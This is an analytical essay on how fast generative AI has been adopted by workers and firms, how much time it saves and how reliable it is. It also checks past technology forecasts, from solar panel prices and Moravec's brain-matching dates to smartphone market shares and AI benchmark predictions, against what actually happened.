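*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the share of workers who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, also counts people who use it only outside work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds data on working hours, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has the newest results. Both figures for hours are averages over all workers, including those who never use AI.

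| Measure | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for anything | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5%, perhaps on a narrower measure |
| Share of work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of work hours it saves, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The August figure for workers is ambiguous. If it counts everyone who uses AI for their job, the share fell by almost five points in three months, more than chance would easily produce with about 3,500 workers in each round. If it counts only people who used AI in the previous week, the share rose slightly from 39.2 percent in May. Use stopped growing on the other measures that summer, but one quarter is weak evidence of a turning point. The share of workers using AI also fell by two points in late 2024 and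 then recovered.

Other surveys also differ on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that the polling firm Gallup found a rise, while Hartley and colleagues found a fall.

The surveys agree more closely that daily use is uncommon. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) worked with Google and the pollster Ipsos to survey nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that in most OECD and G20 countries, 60 to 75 percent of adults use generative AI at least occasionally. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* covers a European Central Bank survey, and Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) covers surveys by Gallup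 and the accounting firm PwC.

| Survey in 2026 | People asked | Use AI for work every day |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Adults in 62 countries | Under 10% |
| Gallup | American employees | 16% |
| European Central Bank | Eurozone workers | About 18% |
| PwC | Workers in 48 countries and regions | 22% |

The OECD's figure is lowest partly because it is a share of individuals, not just workers, and people without a job can't use AI for work even if they use it at home.

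ChatGPT also grew rapidly at first by OpenAI's own counts, from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. The AI Corner, a newsletter, gives the same 900 million for August 2026 without a source, so either growth had stalled or the newsletter was repeating an old number. The share of American adults who say they ever use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, so the last part of that rise is uncertain. Use still differs greatly by age, at 61 percent of adults under 30 and 19 percent of those over 64.

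### Which year to count from

Bick, Blandin and Deming showed in 2024 that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report that 39.4 percent of working-age Americans used it about two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach 20 percent, and the PC took three. In the current version of their series, the figure for AI use in August 2024 is higher, at 44.6 percent. They now report on their tracker that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

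These comparisons count from November 2022 for AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) starts earlier. It divides the history of each technology into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and counts from the first usable product. Esposito and Zhang choose the machines of 1977, including the Apple II, for the PC, and OpenAI's GPT-2 of February 2019 for AI. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

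On this clock, 25 percent of American workers used a computer after seven years and 46 percent after sixteen. Generative AI reached 45 percent after seven years. The internet reached 42 percent about six years after 1995, the starting year Esposito and Zhang use for it, so AI adoption looks no faster than internet adoption. If the count starts at ChatGPT instead, AI reached 45 percent in three and a half years and looks much faster.

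The table applies the three stages to the PC and AI and shows how long it took for nearly half of workers to use each one. The PC reached that level in 1993 and AI in May 2026.

| Start of the clock | PC | Generative AI | How much faster AI was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough: microprocessor (1971), AlexNet (2012) | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 times |
| First usable product: PCs of 1977, GPT-2 (2019) | 16 years | 7 years | 2.2 times |
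| Mass standard: IBM PC (1981), ChatGPT (2022) | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 times |

AI spread faster than the PC from every starting point, but its lead is half as large when measured from the breakthrough instead of the mass standard. Mixing starting points would change the lead even more. For example, measuring the PC from 1971 and AI from 2022 would make AI appear more than six times as fast.

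GPT-2 is a questionable choice for AI's first product. An Apple II owner in 1977 could do the household accounts, but hardly anybody used GPT-2 at work, and OpenAI never built a business on it. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020 would shorten AI's period from seven years to six. The internet's start date of 1995 is also late, because universities had used it for many years by then. That year is closer to the arrival of a mass standard, so ChatGPT seems a fairer comparison than GPT-2.

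AI's fast adoption is also less impressive given that ChatGPT arrived on phones and networks that people already had, and anybody who could type could use it. A worker in 1984 could use a PC only if somebody bought one for a few thousand dollars, and the early internet required a computer and a connection. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives this easy access as one reason for AI's fast adoption, along with its usefulness. In the last-block model, this means the expensive complements were ready first. Fast adoption is therefore good evidence that chatbots were easy to start using, but weaker evidence that they matter as much to people's work as the PC did.

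### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so the same business receives the survey every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau at first asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of firms did in September 2023 and 10 percent by October 2025.

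In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose to 17.3 percent. If the two series are joined, AI adoption appears to have risen by about 70 percent in a month, but most of that jump came from the new question. On the new question alone, the share rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which is still fast growth of more than 40 percent in eleven months. Adoption is much higher among large firms. In Willison's averages, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

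Other surveys give very different totals. According to a Federal Reserve note described by TechInformed, about 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, about 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. All three figures could be correct. Suppose that, of ten firms, nine have ten employees each and don't use AI, while the other has 910 employees and does. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, and they employ 91 percent of workers. If half the large firm's staff use it, 45.5 percent of all workers are users.

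Survey results also depend on who answers. A chief executive may not know that the accounts department uses a chatbot, and may also want the firm to look modern. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. According to Nairametrics, the World Bank put adoption among formal businesses in both Nigeria and the United States at about 40 percent in 2025, more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for the United States that year.

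### How much of their work people do with AI

Counts of users don't measure how deeply people rely on AI, so Bick and colleagues also ask about particular tasks. They ask for each respondent's occupation, then list the ten tasks rated most important for it in a Labor Department database. Respondents mark which tasks they do and which they regularly use AI for.

Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI. But Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. The highest share is for reading documents for technical information, where 61.3 percent of the people who do the task use AI for it. Even in computing jobs, where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for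 different parts of the work.

Computer records also show light use. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers, analysed 443 million working hours at 1,111 organisations. Exame reports that 57 percent of AI users spent less than 1 percent of their hours in AI tools. Such records can miss AI features inside other programs, and many survey respondents may not think of those features as AI.

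Conversation logs record exactly what people ask, but usually not what job they do. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's conversations are classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers have occupations that list this as a separate task. Most of the other people editing documents are presumably lawyers, researchers and managers doing it as part of another task. Logs can show which activities are common, but surveys are better at showing who does them and who doesn't use AI at all.

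Neither kind of data can show directly how much AI is worth. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate time savings in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by asking people how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. The August figure of 2.1 percent is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everybody. People thought AI had saved them about 24 minutes for each hour in which they used it.

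People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. A later METR experiment suggested that AI did make programmers faster, but many no longer wanted to do tasks without it, which made a fair comparison difficult. Their reluctance suggests that they value the tools, but it does not show how much more they produce with them.

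Time saved with AI also does not always lead to more output. A worker who finishes a report early may write another one, improve the first or go home. In the European Central Bank's June survey, 56 percent of people who used AI at work said they got more done and 47 percent said they did better work. An employer or a national statistician would see the extra reports but might easily miss the improved quality and the shorter workday.

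### Unreliable results

An AI model that is right half the time can still be very useful, but someone has to check its work. METR's time horizons show how much a model's reliability depends on the length of the task. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to the models' success rates. In November 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take about 27 minutes.

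If t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the chance of success, these two points fit the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^0.585). Each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to a 95 percent success rate gives a task length of only two minutes. This figure is very rough, because METR has too few tasks to measure high success rates well, and a flawed task can make even a perfect model appear to fail. The original estimate of nearly five hours was also uncertain, ranging from under two hours to about twenty.

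Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. If so, its 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50 percent horizon is almost five hours, that would be 93 minutes. The actual figure is 27 minutes, so the model must have failed at some short tasks for other reasons, perhaps because it lacked a particular skill. Running it again would not help much with those tasks, and a person would need to know which ones they were.

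Newer models do far better. By 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its tasks can measure reliably. But whether a given success rate is good enough depends on how long the results take to check. In an invented example, a task takes an hour by hand and five minutes to give to an AI, and a failure means doing the whole task by hand. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, AI saves time as long as it succeeds more than 42 percent of the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, it must succeed more than 92 percent of the time. A programmer with good automated tests can check quickly, but a doctor may need nearly as long to review a diagnosis as to make one.

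Hürriyet Daily News reports that in a European Central Bank survey, people who used AI without getting more done most often blamed the time needed to check and correct its output. In Gallup's August survey, 21 percent of frequent users reported spending more time reviewing and correcting work than before, although 52 percent reported spending less time gathering information. AI use among medical secretaries is 16.8 percent, well below the 61 percent researchers had predicted from their tasks. Equitable Growth's summary links such gaps to sensitive records and the consequences of mistakes, but their effects can't be separated using the survey.

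This reasonably supports the view that AI still lacks an important part, but only for some kinds of work. Reliability has been improving steadily, so for many tasks it looks more like battery prices, which fell gradually, than like an undiscovered component. LeCun would answer that language models will stop improving before they can be trusted with the remaining tasks. Current horizon measurements can't settle this disagreement because they cover software and similar tasks, where results are unusually easy to check.

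### Work that firms have not reorganised

Software development shows most clearly what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads.

Besides writing code, releasing a program involves deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the changes, and fixing what breaks. If coding originally took about 36 percent of the time, an AI that made it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 percent, assuming everything else took as long as before. That share is plausible, so the gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases doesn't mean the extra code is worthless. However, it might just be longer code that does the same job, and the downloads don't suggest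 that users wanted more programs.

Reviewing code may be the next bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking programmers' work, reported in 2025 that teams using AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, while time spent on reviews rose 91 percent. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, and the company benefits when managers worry about such delays. Still, the last-block model would predict this pattern if AI writes code faster than people can read it.

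Companies also have to give AI the information it needs. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude for complicated tasks had to supply a lot of context, and suggested that some may first need costly work on their data and organisation. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in blaming missing context rather than the model, but the explanation matches Altman's complaint that AI knew too little about him. Whether workers are allowed to use AI also matters. Bick and colleagues found lower use than expected in clerical jobs, which may have strict rules about data, and higher use in jobs that let people decide how to work.

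Firms' use of AI has grown more than its reported effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

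Small firms also adopt AI more readily than they integrate it. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 18 percent of AI users in a Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. The survey covered owners who had been through the bank's training programme, so they are probably keener on new methods than most owners.

One explanation for the weak results is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A general-purpose technology needs investment in training, data and new ways of working, and most accounts don't record the results of that investment as output. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them redesign the work, so the firm produces 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year all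 100 use the new process and produce 115 units, so measured productivity is 15 percent above its original level.

Productivity did not actually fall in this example, because in the first year the firm made a new process as well as 90 units, and the accounts left out the process. In later years the accounts overstated the workers' productivity, because part of the extra output came from that uncounted investment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting such investment in computers and software would have raised the measured level of American productivity by about 16 percent in 2017.

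Some direct evidence of the dip comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), who found that American manufacturers initially became less productive after adopting AI, and that older firms lost the most. Their data end in 2021, so they cover industrial systems such as automatic inspection rather than chatbots. The electric motor fits the same pattern, since manufacturers took a long time to redesign their factories around it.

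But a J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing result, because a fall in productivity can be taken as a sign that firms are investing, while a rise is taken as a sign that AI works. Esposito and Zhang admit a similar problem with their own model of employment. They found no sign through early 2026 that industries more exposed to language models had lost or gained more jobs than others. Their model predicts this if AI spreads over seven years, since total hours worked would dip by only 0.23 percent, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

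A better test would compare the later performance of firms that reorganised around AI with that of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing. Until someone does this well, the evidence moderately supports Huang's reading that the technology has arrived and organisations are slowly catching up. That reading fits the data on software especially well. The OECD takes a similar view of the wider economy and estimates that current adoption could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, most of which hasn't yet appeared in the statistics.

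### Devices and the difficulty of getting started

Several companies have tried to build a device that would be the iPhone of AI. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, began selling its AI Pin in April 2024. The Pin was a badge that answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers complained that it was slow, overheated and often gave wrong answers. The Verge reported that, for part of that summer, customers returned more Pins than they bought. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's technology for $116 million, and Humane switched off the service the Pins relied on.

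The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld, came out in the same month. Its maker promised that it would operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only a few services, and unreliably. A journalist soon ran its software on an ordinary Android phone. The r1 sold about 100,000 units, many more than the Pin, but it gave people little reason to carry a second device.

Both products failed partly because their AI was poor, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem lies in design. They also had to compete with the phone, which already had a screen, a camera and the same chatbots. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, the phone was an old technology with a lot of room to improve. The existing devices that helped ChatGPT spread quickly make it harder for a new device to succeed.

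Meta has had more success by adding AI to glasses, which people already wear. But the glasses it makes with EssilorLuxottica also take photographs and play music, so their sales don't show how many people bought them for the assistant. In September 2025 Meta introduced a $799 pair with a small display and a wristband that detects finger movements. In January 2026 it delayed sales outside the United States, saying that American demand exceeded supply.

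OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to buy io, a company co-founded by Apple's former chief designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. In early 2026, OpenAI told a US court that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027, so Altman's claim that the right product is missing can't be tested on that device yet.

The best evidence for his view comes from people who already have good access to AI and barely use it. Within most occupations, some workers use AI and others with the same tasks don't, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. People who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues think people find further uses more easily after an initial effort to learn AI. Enthusiasts may also have started earlier. But the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that non-users in the European Central Bank's survey often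 named a lack of skills as an obstacle, along with worries about privacy and security.

A product that made those first steps easier could therefore increase use quickly without a better model, as ChatGPT did for GPT-3. It would help less with privacy worries or a firm's disorganised records. A device without a screen might even need a more reliable model than a phone, because its owner can't check a source or skim a draft before acting on a spoken answer.

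## Forecasts checked against what happened

Someone looking at the Simon in 1994 could have tried to predict how fast memory chips would improve, when smartphones would take off, whose phones would win, or what people would eventually use them for. Forecasters have done much better on some of these questions than on others. Altman's admission about timelines concerned the last question.

### Component trends

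The best evidence on component trends comes from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They took the price histories of 53 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each year in those histories, they forecast prices up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly price changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual prices.

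Their method assumes that the average percentage fall in price will continue. Each year also brings some good or bad luck, which later years don't cancel out. For a forecast τ years ahead from m past changes, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is how much the yearly change usually varies, and the error is in the natural logarithm of the price. In the last bracket, τ comes from random yearly changes adding up, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate. A longer history reduces only the second term. The middle fraction allows for estimating K from the same few years.

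The price of solar panels fell by about 10 percent a year between 1980 and 2013, and K was 0.15. A forecast for the next year has a typical error of about 16 percent, which is larger than the expected fall, so there is roughly a one in four chance that the price will rise. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error grows about fivefold over 17 years, but the expected fall grows seventeenfold. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that panels will be cheaper in 17 years than that they will be cheaper next year.

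Good years tend to follow good years, and the formula above predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this. Their corrected central forecast for 2030 is $0.15 per watt, down from $0.82 in 2013, with a 95 percent range from $0.02 to $1.18. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly $0.10 per watt, already below the central forecast for 2030 but well inside the range.

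Predicting when a price will be reached is harder than predicting the price in a given year. The typical error in the price forecast for 2030 is a factor of 2.8, and prices falling 10 percent a year take about ten years to fall that far, so the typical error in the date is about ten years. Memory chip prices fell much faster, by about 36 percent a year, but also more erratically. Over the 13 years between the Simon and the iPhone, the same calculation gives a typical error of about five years. Projecting the Simon's memory forward would have missed the iPhone's by only a year, but with a typical error of five years, a miss that small would have been lucky.

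Other versions of the method do about as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which here means that price falls steadily with time, with Wright's law, which links price to the total number of units made. Their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) checks Wright's law forecasts of wind turbine costs. Actual costs tended to be lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

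Farmer and Lafond's choice of products makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

Chips may also be unusually predictable because their makers planned around the trend. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law. Nobody coordinated the development of touchscreens or mobile browsers in this way.

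### Dates for thinking machines

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the falling price of computing to predict when home computers would match the brain's speed. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion. Moravec concluded that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

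The hardware arrived roughly on time. In 2022 Nvidia released a graphics card for gamers that could do about 83 trillion calculations a second and cost $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 dollars. The comparison with the forecast is loose, because a graphics card reaches this speed only by doing many similar calculations at once.

Moravec also predicted what the machines would do. He thought AI had progressed only as fast as researchers got better computers, and that from 1960 to 1990 most researchers had been stuck with computers that ran about a million instructions a second. He expected machines to overtake people within about fifty years, even at the things people do best, so that forecast is still open. He put physical movement and social interaction among the last skills that machines would match. Computers have learned to hold a conversation while they still can't tidy a kitchen, so he seems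 to have placed social interaction too late.

He also misjudged who would pay. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. Yet in the same paper he explained how a factory could train a program on a big computer and copy it into many small robots. AI companies later did much the same, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips for a single model because its copies could serve millions of customers.

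The economist Robin Hanson noticed the weak point in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), where he asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. The answer changes the forecast date by about twenty years. By Moravec's figures, the biggest supercomputers would have more than enough power for a humanlike machine by about 2008. They did pass 100 trillion calculations a second by then, but nobody had built such a machine, so computing power was evidently not the only thing missing.

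Moravec had pushed his predicted dates back by decades before 1998. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Moon landings could supply the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had changed this to about twenty years, using a supercomputer. In the mid-1980s he settled on 2020 or 2030 and a $10,000 computer. Meanwhile, his estimate of the power needed rose from one trillion operations a second to 100 trillion. The early dates failed mainly because no government paid for the project, which he could not have predicted from computer prices.

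The inventor Ray Kurzweil made much more detailed predictions in 1999 about life in 2019. A blogger later split them into 105 statements for volunteers to score. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on the remaining 10 percent. An earlier assessment had found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong. Kurzweil's own count of his record was far more generous, at 78 percent entirely correct, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster do the scoring.

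His predictions about virtual reality lowered his score badly. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes, and all the volunteers who rated that prediction rejected it. His prediction that most lessons would take place remotely was also false in 2019, but it came true in many places a year later, when the pandemic closed schools. As with the Picturephone, the technology for remote lessons had been available for some time, and a change in circumstances changed how people used it.

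### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Moravec and Kurzweil are only two forecasters, and both are famous partly because of their predictions. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, offers a broader test because it lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Richard Albright asked eight experts to score the hundred technology forecasts from *The Year 2000* for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Each judge rated every forecast from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one (described in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. The judges gave good scores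 to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business computing, and the worst scores to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant only that each item had a good chance. But the book also lists "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83 percent, which implies that each of the hundred on the main list had a higher chance than that.

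It is harder to judge whether 45 percent is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred ideas for comparison. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the judges disagreed about what counted as success.

The results by field are more informative than the overall figure. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict. It probably helped, since a forecaster who expected electronics to become very cheap could infer that businesses would use a lot of them. But eight judges rated the forecasts just after the internet boom, and they may also have been generous to any that sounded like the internet.

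Some of the other forecasts failed even though the technology worked. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives the example of automated grocery and department stores, which he thought were feasible but unwanted. Self-service tills and online supermarkets have since made that verdict less certain. Kay added that anyone projecting the progress of the mid-1960s forward would have overestimated advances in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated only those in electronics.

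### Winning products

Professional analysts had a much easier task in 2011, when they forecast the smartphone market only four years ahead. The phones were already on sale, and Nokia had just agreed to replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. The table gives forecasts from IDC and Gartner, along with the outcome from Gartner (2016). MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* reported the IDC forecast, and Redmond Magazine's *Windows Phone Second to Android by 2015* (2011) reported Gartner's.

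| Operating system | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Share of sales, last quarter of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | 80.7% |
| Windows | 20.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| Apple's iOS | 15.3% | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

Both firms correctly expected Android to lead and Symbian to almost disappear, and both were close on Apple. But they forecast second place for Windows, which finished far behind. Gartner (2015) put Windows at only 1.7 percent in the previous quarter, so the last quarter was not unusually bad for Microsoft. Assuming that Windows would keep its 2011 share of about 5.5 percent would have given an error of about four points instead of eighteen or twenty.

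Gartner's and IDC's forecasts for Windows phones both assumed that most of Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia when its software changed, so their agreement gave less support than two independent forecasts would have. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner Windows Phone To Leapfrog Apple* (2011), Gartner put Microsoft second "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia". IDC expected Symbian to have 20.9 percent of the market in 2011 and Windows to have the same share in 2015. The match may be a coincidence, but IDC's forecast still depended on Nokia keeping most of its customers. Both forecasts failed when those customers bought Android phones instead.

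Some people had doubts immediately. Weintraub (2011), in Fortune's *IDC*, was willing to accept the numbers for 2011 but had no idea where those for 2015 came from, since the market leader had not existed three years earlier. Phone platforms are especially hard to predict because a small early lead can grow into a very large one. Developers write apps for popular phones, and those apps attract more buyers.

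The same analysts predicted the size of the market better than which smartphones people would buy, although their estimate was too low. InformationWeek's *Windows Phone To Be Second By 2015* reports that Gartner expected sales of 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015. Sales had already reached 1.24 billion in 2014, according to Gartner (2015).

### The hype cycle

Gartner also publishes the hype cycle, the best-known general theory of how technologies catch on. It dates from 1995 and plots expectations over time. A new technology attracts attention and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then disappoints people and falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs slowly to a plateau of ordinary, productive use.

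The evidence suggests that most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which enthusiasm peaks, falls into a trough and then recovers as the technology succeeds. A slump in enthusiasm for AI would therefore not necessarily be a stage on the way to success. The investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Over fifty of them appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve in roughly the expected order. In 2024 The Economist estimated that about a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

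These counts depend on how Gartner chose and named the technologies, so they test the charts more than the underlying idea. But they show that it is risky to assume a slump will lead to recovery, which is another case of selection on outcome. Gartner's 2017 chart showed virtual reality moving out of the trough, but by 2025 headset shipments had been falling for more than three years.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models one way booms and busts could arise. Demand attracts investment, investment raises supply, and supply uses up demand, which then recovers. If investment is too high, the system starts to swing between boom and bust. When several technologies affect one another's growth, the swings can become chaotic, which makes their timing practically impossible to predict. Roman and Bertolotti warn that AI could suffer such a bust, but their model is theoretical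 and gives no date for one. It also implies that a bust is avoidable, whereas the hype cycle treats it as a stage every technology goes through.

### Eventual use

Forecasts of how people will use a technology seem less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did little better than anybody else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change.

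Forecasts have been too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviews fifty years of forecasts about American factories. Systems for linking all of a factory's machines and computers fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the internet spread through manufacturing in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones as another technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters. Excessive optimism is common, but forecasters can't correct for it by scaling down every prediction, because some are already too low.

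### AI forecasts that can already be scored

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that attract the most attention, the dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues note that in an analysis of 95 such predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older ones that had already failed. Survey answers are also unstable. In 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Their median date for the automation of all jobs was 2116, 48 years earlier. A lot happened in AI that year, but probably not enough to justify a change that large.

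Forecast dates can also move later, as they have on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In the early 2020s, its estimates for general AI fell from about fifty years away to about five. At the start of 2025, the typical forecast for its more demanding definition was around 2031. By late July 2026 it was October 2032, even though models had improved greatly. The definition may explain some of the shift, because it requires a robot to assemble a model car, and better language models don't necessarily help with that.

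Forecasts of particular test results are easier to score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on four tests in June 2022. The next year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions). The table includes results from both, along with forecasts of AI's effects on work and business.

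| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems, in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, in June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool AI, in June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
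| Effect of AI on programmers' time in METR's 2025 trial | 39% less (economists), 38% less (AI researchers) | 19% more |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025, as the company forecast in 2024 | $11.6 billion | About $13 billion |
| AI writing 90% of code, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei forecast in March 2025 | By September 2025 | About 80% at Anthropic itself in May 2026 |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress on mathematics. Steinhardt's group expected a score of 52 percent on MATH in 2025, and AI nearly reached that score in 2022. In the institute's tournament, the typical expert expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the typical superforecaster expected it in 2035. The institute reported in 2026 that its newer panel of experts also seemed to be underestimating progress on tests.

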